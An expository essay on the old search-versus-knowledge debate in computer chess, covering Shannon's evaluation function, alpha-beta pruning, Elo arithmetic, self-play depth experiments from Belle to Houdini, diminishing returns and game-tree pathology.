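# Search or Knowledge? How Credit Was Divided in Computer Chess and Go, and What That Shows About Reasoning Models

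## How a chess program chooses a move, and what it means to credit search or knowledge

Since about 1950, nearly all chess programs and machines have combined search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies, with knowledge, facts about chess that help to separate good positions from bad ones. The programs grew stronger for decades, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Throughout, their builders argued about where the strength came from. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes two early approaches. Some programmers tried to make programs recognise patterns and form strategies as people do, while others relied on the computer's ability to calculate and had it look at every position to a certain depth.

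People had the same argument again about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and then about reasoning models, which are language models that developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The chess version is the oldest. It is also the easiest to analyze, because a chess program has few parts and its results are wins, draws and losses.

### The game tree

A position and everything that can follow from it form a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to a new position. One move by one player is a ply, so a move by White and an answer by Black make two plies. Arthur Samuel introduced the term in a 1959 paper on machine learning, according to Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991). The average number of moves available in a position is the branching factor, which Marsland puts at about 35 for chess.

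No computer can follow this tree to its end. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) assumed about 30 legal moves in each position and a game of 40 moves by each side, and estimated that there are 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that checked one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. Storing the right move for every position is also impractical, since there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. A program therefore has to stop its search early and score positions in which the game is not over.

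### The evaluation function

The rule that scores a position without looking further ahead is the evaluation function. In the example that Shannon gave, the program counts each feature for both sides, subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies the difference by a weight and adds up the results. With n for White's count of a feature, n′ for Black's and w for the weight, the score is

f = w₁(n₁ − n₁′) + w₂(n₂ − n₂′) + …

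and his weights were these:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Mobility | 0.1 |

The first five rows count material, with the pawn as the unit. The king is worth 200, more than everything else on the board combined, so losing it outweighs any other gain. Doubled, backward and isolated pawns are weaknesses, so each lowers the score. Mobility is the number of legal moves a side has. Suppose White is a pawn ahead, has two isolated pawns where Black has none, and can make six more legal moves than Black. The score is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = +0.6, slightly in White's favor.

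All of this knowledge is hand-written, since a person chose the features and set the weights. Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates, and he thought such principles were only statistically valid, since each probably has a counterexample. The formula also fails in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces shows White a queen ahead, but that advantage disappears one ply later.

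### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

The program uses a procedure called minimax to turn these scores into a move. It scores the positions at the edge of its search and works back to the current position, taking the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is, on the assumption that each side will choose the move with the best score for itself.

Shannon illustrated this with three moves for White and three replies to each. If Black always chooses the best reply, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6. The nine scores below are invented to fit those values.

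| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +3 | +1 |
| B | −7, −2, 0 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, +5 | −6 |

White plays A, but the program does not need to score all nine positions to choose it. After establishing that A guarantees +1, it turns to B, where the first Black reply it checks is worth −7. It can skip Black's other replies to B, because B is already worse than A whatever they lead to. With C, it has to score two replies before it finds one below +1, and it can then skip the last. It reaches the same decision after scoring six positions.

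This saving is called alpha-beta pruning. Alpha and beta are two bounds that the program keeps as it searches: the score White is already sure of and the score Black is already sure of. The program abandons any line that falls outside them. This never changes the value that minimax would have found at the root, so a program that uses alpha-beta pruning still counts as searching every move.

How much the program saves depends on the order in which it tries the moves. Had it looked at Black's −6 reply to C before the others, it would have scored only five positions. Had it taken White's moves in the order C, B, A, and Black's replies to B in the order 0, −2, −7, it would have scored all nine. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 that, for a uniform tree with W moves in each position and a depth of D plies, the smallest number of end positions a program can get away with is

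W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

where the brackets round D/2 up and down. The small tree has W = 3 and D = 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess, with W = 35, plain minimax to four plies scores about 1.5 million end positions, and perfectly ordered alpha-beta scores 2,449. At eight plies the figures are about 2.25 trillion and 3 million. For roughly twice the work of a plain four-ply search, then, alpha-beta can reach eight plies.

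This required no new machine. Marsland dates the published idea of pruning to 1958, and reports that Knuth and Moore traced it further back to John McCarthy and his group at MIT. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* quotes McCarthy's remark that the early chess programmers, including Turing and Shannon, had not noticed it. McCarthy had an interest in the matter, but Shannon's paper supports his claim about Shannon, because its estimates of the computation needed assume that the machine scores every variation.

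### Type A and Type B programs

Shannon divided chess programs into two classes. A Type A program uses full-width search, which many writers call brute force. It considers all variations out to a fixed number of moves and then applies minimax. A Type B program uses selective search, exploring only moves that pass some test of plausibility and following forcing lines until the position is quiet.

Shannon thought Type A would be both slow and weak. Three moves by each side produce about a billion positions, so a machine scoring one position per microsecond would need more than 16 minutes for a single move and 10 hours for its half of a 40-move game. It would see only three moves ahead, and it would stop there even with a king in check. Human masters work differently. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked masters to think aloud over a position, and in the case Shannon reproduced,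 the master looked at 16 variations and 44 positions.

Most early programmers followed Shannon's preference for Type B. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Type B Strategy*, Alex Bernstein's program tried seven moves at each of four plies, which makes 2,401 final positions, and MIT's Mac Hack tried fifteen at each of the first two plies, then nine, then fewer. If the right move was eighth on Bernstein's list, his program would miss it however much further it calculated. Marsland quotes David Slate and Larry Atkin, who wrote the Northwestern University program, calling this "the major design problem in selective search". According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search*, Type B remained more popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient full-width algorithms put Type A ahead. Today's programs are closer to Type A but keep some of Type B's selectivity.

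Both types of program used search and knowledge. Full-width programs adopted one of the two parts of Type B, quiescence search. This is a short extra search of captures and similar moves at the edge of the tree, which continues until the position is calm enough to score. Deciding what counts as calm takes chess knowledge, and a poor decision can lead to a wrong score even after a deep search. Marsland gives a position in which Black is bound to lose the queen to a bishop. Black can delay the loss beyond an eight-ply search by sacrificing four pawns, one after another, to block the bishop. A program that extends its search only for captures will then score the position as if the sacrifices had saved the queen. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Searching deeper moves the horizon further off, and a better test for unsettled positions makes the effect rarer, but Marsland reports that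 all programs of his day still showed it.

Shannon complained that even with both improvements, Type B relied too much on "brute force" calculation, and he did not regard it as the knowledge-based alternative. He imagined a further kind of program that would recognise standard situations such as pins and typical sacrifices. But he also advised against copying human players, since computers are fast and accurate but poor at recognition.

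### Elo ratings

To divide up credit for an improvement, one has to measure the improvement, and in chess the usual measure is the Elo rating, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has R_B, the expected score of A in a game between them is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent this gives 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should score about 76 points, for instance with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. The formula also works backwards: a program that scores 76 per cent against its own earlier version has gained about 200 points.

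Only differences between Elo ratings matter, and in the Elo model they add up. If one program is rated 100 points above a second, and the second 100 above a third, the first is 200 above the third. Expected scores do not add up this way, since a 200-point gap predicts a score of 76 per cent and a 400-point gap predicts 91 per cent, well short of double the advantage over an even score. This is why people who divide up the credit for progress in computer chess do it in Elo points. But a rating measures a player relative to a particular pool of opponents, so a list made from games between computers need not agree with one made from games between people.

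### Four contributors

At least four things have changed in chess programs over the years, though "search against knowledge" suggests only two. Faster hardware examines more positions per second. Better search algorithms reach the same depth with fewer positions, or spend their effort on more useful lines. Hand-written knowledge is the features, weights and rules that people put in. Learned knowledge is what a program acquires by training on games or data and stores in its parameters. Shannon already proposed a higher-level program that would change the evaluation function's coefficients according to the results of past games, though he considered the methods he could think of not very practical.

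Faster hardware and better algorithms are easy to confuse because both let a program search deeper. With well-ordered alpha-beta, one more ply takes on average about six times as much work (the square root of 35). A program can therefore search one ply deeper if it runs on a chip six times as fast, or if a better algorithm lets it visit a sixth of the positions on the old chip. An increase from six plies to seven doesn't show which of the two happened. One algorithmic improvement is the transposition table, which stores positions already searched so that the program need not analyse them again when a different order of moves leads to them. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) found in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* that recognising these repeats cuts the smallest possible nine-ply chess tree by a factor of 4. If looking up positions took no time, that would be equivalent to a computer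 four times as fast, or about three quarters of a ply.

Hardware and algorithms also amplify each other's effects. A computer 35 times faster lets a plain minimax program search one ply deeper and a well-ordered alpha-beta program two plies deeper. The second ply requires both the faster computer and the better algorithm, so no rule of arithmetic assigns the credit for it to either one.

Search depth also depends partly on knowledge. Alpha-beta works best when the program tries the strongest move first, and guessing that move takes some knowledge of chess. One old rule is to try captures first, starting with captures of the most valuable piece, because a capture often refutes a bad move. Plaat and colleagues measured move ordering in three tournament programs, including the chess program Phoenix, on 20 test positions. When the programs cut a line short, the first move they tried caused the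 cut-off more than 90 to 95 per cent of the time at deeply searched positions. Near the edge of the tree, the figure for Phoenix was about 90 per cent. Part of that skill came from the history heuristic, a running count of which moves had caused cut-offs elsewhere in the same search. It is hard to say whether such a count is search or knowledge, because no person wrote it in and the program discards it afterwards.

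Faster hardware also lets a program use more knowledge. Each feature in an evaluation function takes time to compute, and one that halves the program's speed reduces its search depth by about four tenths of a ply, so it helps only if the better judgement outweighs that loss. A faster machine can compute the feature and still search as deeply. Marsland describes how Cray Blitz, a program that ran on a Cray supercomputer, began as a selective searcher that discarded moves in every position, often for a saving too small to justify the risk. The faster computer let it search all moves and still keep much of its slow-to-compute chess knowledge. Someone who counted only processor speed would credit hardware with everything that followed, including the effect of knowledge that a slower machine would not have had time to use. Hardware and knowledge are even harder to separate when the knowledge is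 learned, because hardware also does the training before the game starts.

### Three meanings of credit

Even with the four contributors separated, "what deserves the credit?" can be a question about shares, about necessity or about the next investment, and the answers can differ. An invented program, Castor, shows how. Between 1980 and 1990 its author wrote a better evaluation function and moved the program to a faster computer, and its rating rose from 1800 to 2200. Suppose that someone later runs both versions on both machines:

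| | 1980 computer | 1990 computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 software | 1800 | 2000 |
| 1990 software | 2100 | 2200 |

Each factor's share of the 400-point gain depends on which one changes first. If the computer changes first, hardware adds 200 points and software then adds another 200. If the software changes first, it adds 300 points and hardware adds the remaining 100. Averaging the two orders, which is a reasonable convention, gives software 250 points and hardware 150. A single percentage is a fact about the program, independent of any convention, only when the gains simply add, as they would if the bottom right cell held 2300.

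Whether an improvement was necessary depends on the result being explained. Suppose that in 1990 Castor wins a long match against a master rated 2150. With either the old computer or the old software, it would have been the weaker side, so both improvements were probably necessary, and each could be given full credit for the win. Against a master rated 1950, either improvement alone would have made Castor the favourite, so neither was necessary. Necessity therefore cannot be used to divide credit into shares, because the total may be 200 per cent or zero.

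Someone deciding where to spend money in 1991 needs yet another number, the gain from the next unit of effort on each factor. Perhaps a year's budget spent on processors would add 50 points to Castor, while the same budget spent on a chess master's advice would add 15 because the obvious features are already in place. Hardware would then be the better purchase, even though software supplied the larger average share of the past gain. The reverse could equally be true.

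The next gain is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on how much improvement is still possible. By 1994 researchers had reported chess programs whose search trees were only 1.2 to 2.2 times the theoretical minimum size, which suggested that better search algorithms could reduce them little further. Plaat and colleagues argued that this minimum was too high, because researchers had calculated it using the first move found to refute a line, when another move might refute it with a much smaller tree. The true minimum takes too much computation to find, but their upper bounds on it were significantly lower than the accepted figure. One improvement they derived from this, an additional check of the transposition table, made the search tree significantly smaller and reduced running time.

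## Experiments on a single program: deeper search against more knowledge

To measure the effect of search or knowledge separately, an experimenter can make two copies of a program, change one thing in one copy, and have them play each other. The result must then come from that difference or from luck. Most such experiments changed the search depth, because that only requires changing one number. Removing knowledge takes more work, and fewer people have tried it.

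### Belle against Belle

Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built a chess machine called Belle at Bell Labs. In the late 1970s Thompson ran twenty-game matches between copies of Belle, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. Belle(3), the copy that searched three plies, scored 4 points out of 20 against Belle(4), and Belle(4) scored 5.5 out of 20 against Belle(5).

Solving the Elo formula for the rating gap D gives

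D = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

where w is the stronger side's share of the points. Belle(4) took 16 of the 20 points from Belle(3), so w is 0.8 and the gap is 400 × log₁₀ 4, or 241 points. Belle(5) took 14.5 points from Belle(4), which makes w 0.725 and the gap 168 points. From three plies to eight, the gain averaged 246 points a ply, as Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, reports.

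Condon and Thompson then had six copies, searching four to nine plies, play one another in every pairing, for 300 games. The average gain fell to 217 points a ply. Ratings rose in a straight line from four plies to six and more slowly after that. Monty Newborn, a computer scientist and chess programmer, later described the gains as falling off above a rating of about 2000. In a 2005 interview Thompson said the curve had to flatten somewhere, but he had measured only its steep part and couldn't tell where the bend was. At the time, he had roughly extrapolated that a machine searching 12 or 13 plies could compete for the world title.

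Twenty games are too few to support much of this. Heinz gives the standard error of a score w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n). For Belle(5) against Belle(4) that is 0.10, so the 95 per cent range for the true score runs from 0.53 to 0.92. The extra ply could therefore have added anywhere from 20 to 426 rating points. Heinz examined every self-play series in chess published before his own and found none with enough games to measure the differences reliably. He estimated that testing for a slowdown takes at least 1,000 games per match.

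### Points per ply and points per doubling

Newborn compared the number of positions that various programs searched in three minutes with their tournament ratings, and concluded that doubling a program's speed adds about 100 points. Comparing this with Thompson's figures requires converting it to points per ply. If each extra ply multiplies the work by 5.5, searching one ply deeper in the same time takes log₂ 5.5, or 2.46, doublings of speed, which at 100 points each makes 246. Condon and Thompson rounded this to 250 and found that it fitted Belle between four and six plies.

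The agreement between Newborn's figure and Belle's is weaker evidence than it looks. Newborn compared different programs, and those on faster machines may also have had better algorithms or evaluation functions, so part of his 100 points may be due to software. Belle's figure avoids this problem but rests on very few games.

Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next fifteen years. The series that Heinz collected are these:

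| Program | Year | Advantage of the stronger copy | Games per match | Average gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | one ply (3 to 8 plies) | 20 | 246 |
| Belle | 1983 | one ply (4 to 9 plies) | 20 | 217 |
| TechMate | 1988 | twice the time | 32 or more | 156 |
| HITECH | 1990 | one ply (4 to 9 plies) | 16 | 195 |
| LOTECH | 1990 | one ply (4 to 9 plies) | 16 | 232 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | twice the speed | 50 | 109 |
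| Phoenix | 1996 | one ply (3 to 9 plies) | 20 | 228 |
| The Turk | 1997 | one ply (3 to 9 plies) | 80 | 200 |

LOTECH was a version of HITECH with less chess knowledge. The gains per ply were all between 195 and 246 points, although the programs came from different authors and ran on different machines. Zugzwang's gains did not slow over nine successive doublings, and The Turk's advantage from an extra ply grew slightly beyond six plies.

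The time needed to search one more ply varies between programs. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Depth* reports that Ed Schröder, who ran a similar series with his program ProDeo, put its branching factor at roughly 2, so each extra ply about doubled the search time. A gain of 100 points a ply in ProDeo would therefore equal, per doubling of computing time, a gain of 246 points a ply in Belle. The meaning of "depth" also varies. In theory a fixed-depth search follows every line to the same length, but Heinz writes that most experimenters set only a nominal depth and let the program extend some lines and cut others short as it normally would. A nine-ply search by a program with many rules for doing this may look much further ahead in sharp positions than a nine-ply search with plain alpha-beta.

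### Diminishing returns

Even if each extra ply adds the same playing strength, the work multiplies with each one. If one ply takes 5.5 times the work, two plies take about 30 times and three take about 166 times. Chess programmers use "diminishing returns" to mean that the gain itself shrinks with each further ply or doubling of the work.

Heinz ran an experiment large enough to test this. He used Fritz 6, one of the strongest commercial programs of the day, partly because other people could buy it and repeat the test. At his request, its publisher added an option for the program to play itself at unequal depths. The copies played each opening twice, with colors reversed. Heinz confirmed that the openings were fair with a preliminary match of 2,500 games between identical copies searching eight plies, in which White scored 51.4 per cent. He then ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games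 each between copies whose search depths differed by one ply.

| Plies | Wins for deeper copy | Draws | Losses | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 against 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
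| 12 against 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain halves between the second match and the last. Heinz concluded with 95 per cent confidence that returns diminish, but he could not rule out a constant gain from eight plies to twelve. His test treated every two draws as a win and a loss, which exaggerates the role of chance when half the games are drawn. If draws count as draws, the standard error for twelve plies against eleven is 1.0 percentage point instead of 1.5, and the fall in the score from 66.4 per cent (nine against eight) to 61.9 per cent is almost four standard errors. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, so the gain probably did shrink over that range.

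As depth increased, the deeper copy won less often because more games ended in draws, but it lost about as often. As both copies get stronger, the shallower one makes fewer mistakes serious enough to lose. Two perfect players would always get the same result from a given opening, so extra search could not put one ahead of the other.

A 2013 series of matches with Houdini 3, a later commercial program, covered a wider range. Search was measured in positions, or nodes, per move, and in each match one copy of the program was allowed twice as many nodes as the other. Every second match is listed here.

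| Nodes per move | Gain from the doubling (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling fits only a short stretch of this curve, near the bottom of the table. A similar series with Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, also showed steep gains at low speeds and smaller ones at high speeds. In the first match of that series, one copy had 90 seconds and the other had 45, and the copy with more time came out 14 points stronger. The match had only 100 games, so the margin of error is probably as large as the gain.

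In a 1996 online discussion opened by Jouni Uski, John Stanback guessed that each doubling would add about 10 per cent less than the one before. He started from 70 points, so under his rule the total gain could never exceed 700. Houdini's gains fell by an average of 13 per cent per doubling, but the eleven matches don't show whether that decline would continue. If it did, all the doublings after the last one in the table would together add about 550 points. If the gains instead settled at some small constant, the total would have no limit.

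People also disagreed about which search depths a fair test should compare. The wiki's page on depth includes the objection that twelve plies against eleven is a smaller proportional advantage than six against five, so six against five should be compared with twelve against ten. But one more ply multiplies the work by roughly the same factor at any depth. Someone paying for computer time will care about the gain from each doubling of that time, and by that measure the Fritz and Houdini results show diminishing returns.

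Another kind of experiment, which involves no games, has a program search a set of positions deeper and deeper and counts how often its choice of move changes. Newborn did this in 1985 with Belle on 447 positions, and the results closely matched those of Thompson's self-play. But in 1997 Robert Hyatt and Newborn found that Hyatt's program Crafty still changed its move about 15 to 17 per cent of the time at each ply from nine to fourteen, with hardly any decline. Heinz found a rate of about 15 per cent at sixteen plies with his own program, DarkThought. These results are compatible with Heinz's games with Fritz, because a new move may be only slightly better than the old one, or no better, so the gain in points can shrink while the rate of changes stays steady.

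Self-play probably also exaggerates the value of depth. Two copies of a program share an evaluation function and its weaknesses, so they rarely differ in which positions they aim for. The deeper copy can usually calculate everything its opponent does, plus one more ply, on every move. A program by another author has different strengths, which will decide some games regardless of depth. An extra ply worth 200 rating points against a copy is therefore likely to be worth less against a variety of programs. Heinz called the size of rating differences in self-play an unresolved question, but he still considered self-play the best available method for studying the dispute over search and knowledge.

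### Why looking further ahead helps at all

It is difficult to prove that a deeper search gives a better move. A program that searches nine plies still relies on an imperfect evaluation function, and it combines many more of that function's errors than a program that searches three. Nau (1980) showed in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there are infinitely many game trees in which searching deeper makes the decision more and more random. Nau (1983) called such trees pathological. In 1980, the computer scientist Don Beal reached a similar result, which he called "disappointing," from a model of minimax in which the values carried back up the tree were slightly less trustworthy than the evaluation function alone.

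A small calculation with a model like Beal's shows how this can happen. Suppose that every position is either won or lost for the side to move, that each position has two legal moves, and that the values of the two resulting positions are independent. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If the share p of won positions is the same at every level of the tree, then p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618. Suppose also that the evaluation function misjudges one position in ten.

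To see that a position is lost, the program has to judge both replies correctly, so its chance of a mistake rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Many won positions have only one winning move, and a mistake about that move usually makes the position look lost. Minimax corrects some errors in other positions, but too few to compensate, so the average error rises to 11.7 per cent after one ply and 14.1 per cent after two.

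The result changes completely if positions with the same parent have the same value. Suppose half of all positions are won and both moves always lead to the same result. The program then overlooks a win only if it misjudges both moves.

| Plies searched | Error if sibling positions are independent | Error if sibling positions have the same value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 10.0% |
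| 2 | 14.1% | 2.8% |

Both columns show extreme cases. Under independence, the program can infer nothing from a good position about the positions one move later. If siblings always have the same value, the choice of move makes no difference to the result. Chess lies somewhere between, since most moves change the situation only a little. Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, proposed in 1982 that this clustering of similar values lets minimax avoid the pathology. Nau's *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* found that the pathology could disappear in simulated trees with strong dependencies between siblings.

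Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, agreed in 1984 that strong dependencies would remove the pathology but doubted that chess has them, since a player who tries can spoil almost any good position in one move. He instead credited traps and blunders, which end some lines of play early. The results of those lines are certain, and a deeper search finds more of them.

Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, in *Search Versus Knowledge*, tested both explanations on the endgame of king and rook against king, for which a database gives the exact number of moves to mate in all 28,056 distinct positions. They corrupted these numbers with random noise of an adjustable typical size and ran minimax on the result to depths of up to 32 plies. This endgame has both clustered values and plenty of blunders, since White can lose the rook within two moves. Yet deeper search made the backed-up numbers only slightly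 more accurate at best, and made some of them worse.

Sadikov and colleagues traced the problem to a bias. White picks the move with the lowest estimated number of moves to mate, and the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low. Minimax therefore makes the position look better for White than it is. But the bias is about the same for every move, so it hardly affects which move is chosen. After they corrected for it, the error of the reasonably accurate evaluation functions fell sharply with depth.

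They then had the corrupted programs play out 25,233 positions against a perfect defender. With noise of about a quarter of a move, White played almost perfectly without any search. With moderate noise, deeper search shortened the wins up to a plateau, which differed between evaluation functions. With noise of five moves or more, White couldn't force mate within the required 50 moves. In this endgame, the quality of the knowledge limited how much deeper search could help. A simple endgame may exaggerate this effect, because it consists entirely of slow progress towards a distant mate.

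In complete games, deeper search can help even when the evaluation function contains no knowledge. The Chess Programming Wiki reports a 1994 experiment by Beal and Martin Smith in which programs that assigned random numbers to the positions at the end of each search played better as they searched deeper. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of two averages 0.67 and the best of ten averages 0.91. Minimax on random numbers therefore favors positions in which a side has many moves and its opponent has few, so search alone produces the preference for mobility that Shannon added to his formula by hand.

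Theorists have since made the models more realistic. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, used positions with a range of values and found that modelling the evaluation function's errors properly was enough to remove the pathology. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, still listed which factors matter most as a long-unanswered question.

### Taking knowledge out

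Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the chess program Phoenix, matched programs with different amounts of chess knowledge against each other to find out which knowledge is important and whether too much can be bad (Schaeffer, 1984). He continued this work in his 1986 doctoral thesis, *Experiments in Search and Knowledge*. More knowledge takes more time to apply, and it can also do harm when one piece is misleading without another. For example, a program that gets a bonus for advancing pawns towards the enemy king, but has no rule about its own king's safety, may open its own defences.

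In the best-known experiment of this kind, published in 1990, Hans Berliner and his colleagues used their chess machine HITECH and LOTECH, the same machine with most of its knowledge removed. They ran each at every depth from four plies to nine, and the twelve resulting versions played 16 games in each of 66 pairings, or 1,056 games in all. HITECH gained an average of 195 rating points a ply and LOTECH gained 232, so on these figures extra depth helped the program with less knowledge more.

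In the discussion that Uski opened, Hyatt said that an extra ply had helped HITECH more than LOTECH, though he did not have the paper in front of him. In Heinz's figures, it helped LOTECH more. Andreas Junghanns, who co-wrote the program The Turk, would not draw any conclusion from the experiment, because each match had only 16 games, one crucial value was an estimate and another looked like an anomaly. Heinz also found the results statistically insignificant. The experiment was too small to show whether the value of a ply depends on what the program knows.

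### The noisy oracle

*Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited* (Junghanns and Schaeffer, 1997) presents a revised graph of the tradeoff between search and knowledge, supported by experiments in chess, Othello and checkers. Junghanns and Schaeffer start from the fact that a program with perfect knowledge of a game needs no search, and one that can search to the end of the game needs no knowledge. Every practical program lies between these extremes, and its designer trades one against the other.

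Their measure was what they called a "noisy oracle". An oracle would know the correct move in every position, and a noisy one is sometimes wrong. Chess has no perfect oracle outside fully solved endgames, so grading single decisions requires an imperfect one. The obvious candidate is a much deeper search of the same position. Grading decisions provides more data than counting wins, because a game gives only one result for dozens of moves.

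By this measure, Junghanns and Schaeffer found that their model held in chess too. They argued that the earlier reports of a steady gain per ply were misleading and resulted from properties of chess and of chess programs. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues had noted that a program searching one ply deeper scores roughly 80 per cent in chess at every depth tried, whereas the benefit clearly shrinks in Othello and checkers. They attributed the chess result to the high error rate of chess programs and to very long self-play games.

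An invented example shows how errors and long games could hide a slowdown. Suppose the chance of a losing mistake on any move halves with each extra ply, from 4 per cent to 2 to 1, and a game lasts until somebody makes such a mistake. The shallower program makes the first one about two times in three, whether the rates are 4 and 2 per cent or 2 and 1, so the score stays the same even though the first extra ply prevented two mistakes per hundred moves and the next prevented only one. The slowdown shows in the score only when games start to end before either side has made a mistake, which means more draws. Fritz 6 had more draws at every step.

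Heinz was not persuaded by their statistics and doubted that the claim would survive rigorous testing, but his own games with Fritz later confirmed that returns diminish in chess. Junghanns stated the theory's claim about knowledge most plainly in the 1996 discussion, saying that the worse a program's knowledge is, the more it gains from search and the later the slowdown begins.

Later experiments supported a link between a program's knowledge and diminishing returns from deeper search. Sadikov and Bratko (2006), in *Search Versus Knowledge Revisited Again*, found that the amount of knowledge influences when the returns start to diminish. Guid and Bratko (2007) had Crafty, Rybka and Shredder search more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that diminishing returns depend on the quality of the evaluation function and on how much the position favors either side.

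In *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search*, Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues (1993) describe how their checkers program Chinook lost a world championship match to Marion Tinsley in August 1992, with two wins to his four. They concluded that the brute-force techniques of the time would not be enough to beat human champions in games as complex as checkers. In a forum post, *In chess we will reach diminishing returns just like in Checckers 1994*, Fierz (2003) calculated that their 40-game self-play matches left an error of 5 or 6 percentage points and that the results were not significant, although he thought the conclusion was correct.

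### Fixed depth and fixed time

An experiment at fixed depth does not penalize a program for knowledge that slows its evaluation function, because both copies search the same number of plies however long that takes. In a tournament, both programs have the same time limit, so a slower evaluation function reduces search depth.

A hypothetical feature adds 90 points at fixed depth but halves the program's speed. At fixed time, it would lose 10 points on a machine where doubling the speed adds 100 points, as in Newborn's rule. It would gain 11 where a doubling adds only 79, as in Houdini's last match. At 4,000 nodes per move, where the last doubling gave Houdini 303 points, it would lose 213. A fixed-depth test would show a gain of 90 points in all three cases.

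Faster hardware therefore reduces the playing strength a program loses by spending time on knowledge, because the gain from another doubling of speed shrinks. The same feature could be too slow to be worth including in 1980 and worth including in 2010. Fixed-time tests show whether a feature helps a program win games, but each result holds only for one speed. Fixed-depth tests measure the quality of the knowledge separately from the time it takes to compute, so they can't show whether the program should use it.

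### When the value of knowledge depends on depth

Even at fixed depth, knowledge need not have a constant value. The HITECH and LOTECH averages can show what this would mean for credit, if one takes them at face value despite the small number of games. Assume, since the averages alone do not give this figure, that HITECH was 300 points stronger than LOTECH when both searched four plies. With 195 points a ply for HITECH and 232 for LOTECH, the ratings relative to the weakest version are these:

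| | 4 plies | 9 plies |
|---|---|---|
| LOTECH | 0 | 1,160 |
| HITECH | 300 | 1,275 |

The knowledge is worth 300 points at four plies and 115 at nine. The strongest version is 1,275 points better than the weakest. If the knowledge is added first, it gets 24 per cent of the credit for that improvement, and if the depth is added first, the knowledge gets 9 per cent. The split depends on the order, as it did with the invented program Castor, but here the slopes come from an experiment.

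If Hyatt's recollection was right and HITECH gained more from each ply, the gap would widen with depth, and knowledge would help more at nine plies than at four. There are plausible reasons for either result. A deep search can find by calculation some of what a rule would supply, such as that a piece is about to be trapped, which makes the rule redundant. Other knowledge concerns matters too slow for any search to reach, such as a weak pawn that will fall thirty moves later, and it can matter more once both sides have stopped losing pieces to short tactics. A program with mostly tactical features should behave as LOTECH and HITECH did in Heinz's table, but one with more long-term features may not.

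A deeper search can make a feature partly redundant, but the time spent computing that feature also matters less as the returns from speed diminish. Whether a faster machine raises or lowers the value of a given piece of knowledge therefore depends on which falls more quickly, its benefit or the playing strength lost to the time it takes. The answer can differ between features in the same program.

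## Match results and builders' accounts, from Belle to Deep Blue

Most people in the dispute relied on tournament and match results and on what the builders wrote afterwards, rather than on controlled experiments. Two programs in a tournament usually differ in hardware, algorithms, knowledge and amount of testing, so the result shows which one was stronger but not why. Builders understand the reasons better than anyone else, but they often have a stake in the answer.

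### Chess 4.x, Belle and Chaos

Slate and Atkin's Northwestern program, called Chess, searched selectively until 1973, when they rewrote it as Chess 4.0, a full-width program that examined every move. Chess 4.0 was the favorite at the first world championship for computers, in Stockholm in 1974, but it lost to the selective program Chaos, and the Soviet program Kaissa took the title. Chess 4.6 won the next championship, in Toronto in 1977. Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977) reports that it beat Belle in the final and Kaissa in an exhibition game the following night. Because both Chess 4.6 and Kaissa had moved to faster computers since 1974, Marsland attributes the exhibition result to the far greater development and testing of Chess 4.6.

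In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Feng-hsiung Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for Deep Blue, credits Northwestern's Chess 4.5 with first showing that an engineering approach based on fast hardware might work better than imitating human thinking. He calls all modern chess machines clones of Chess 4.5 in one way or another.

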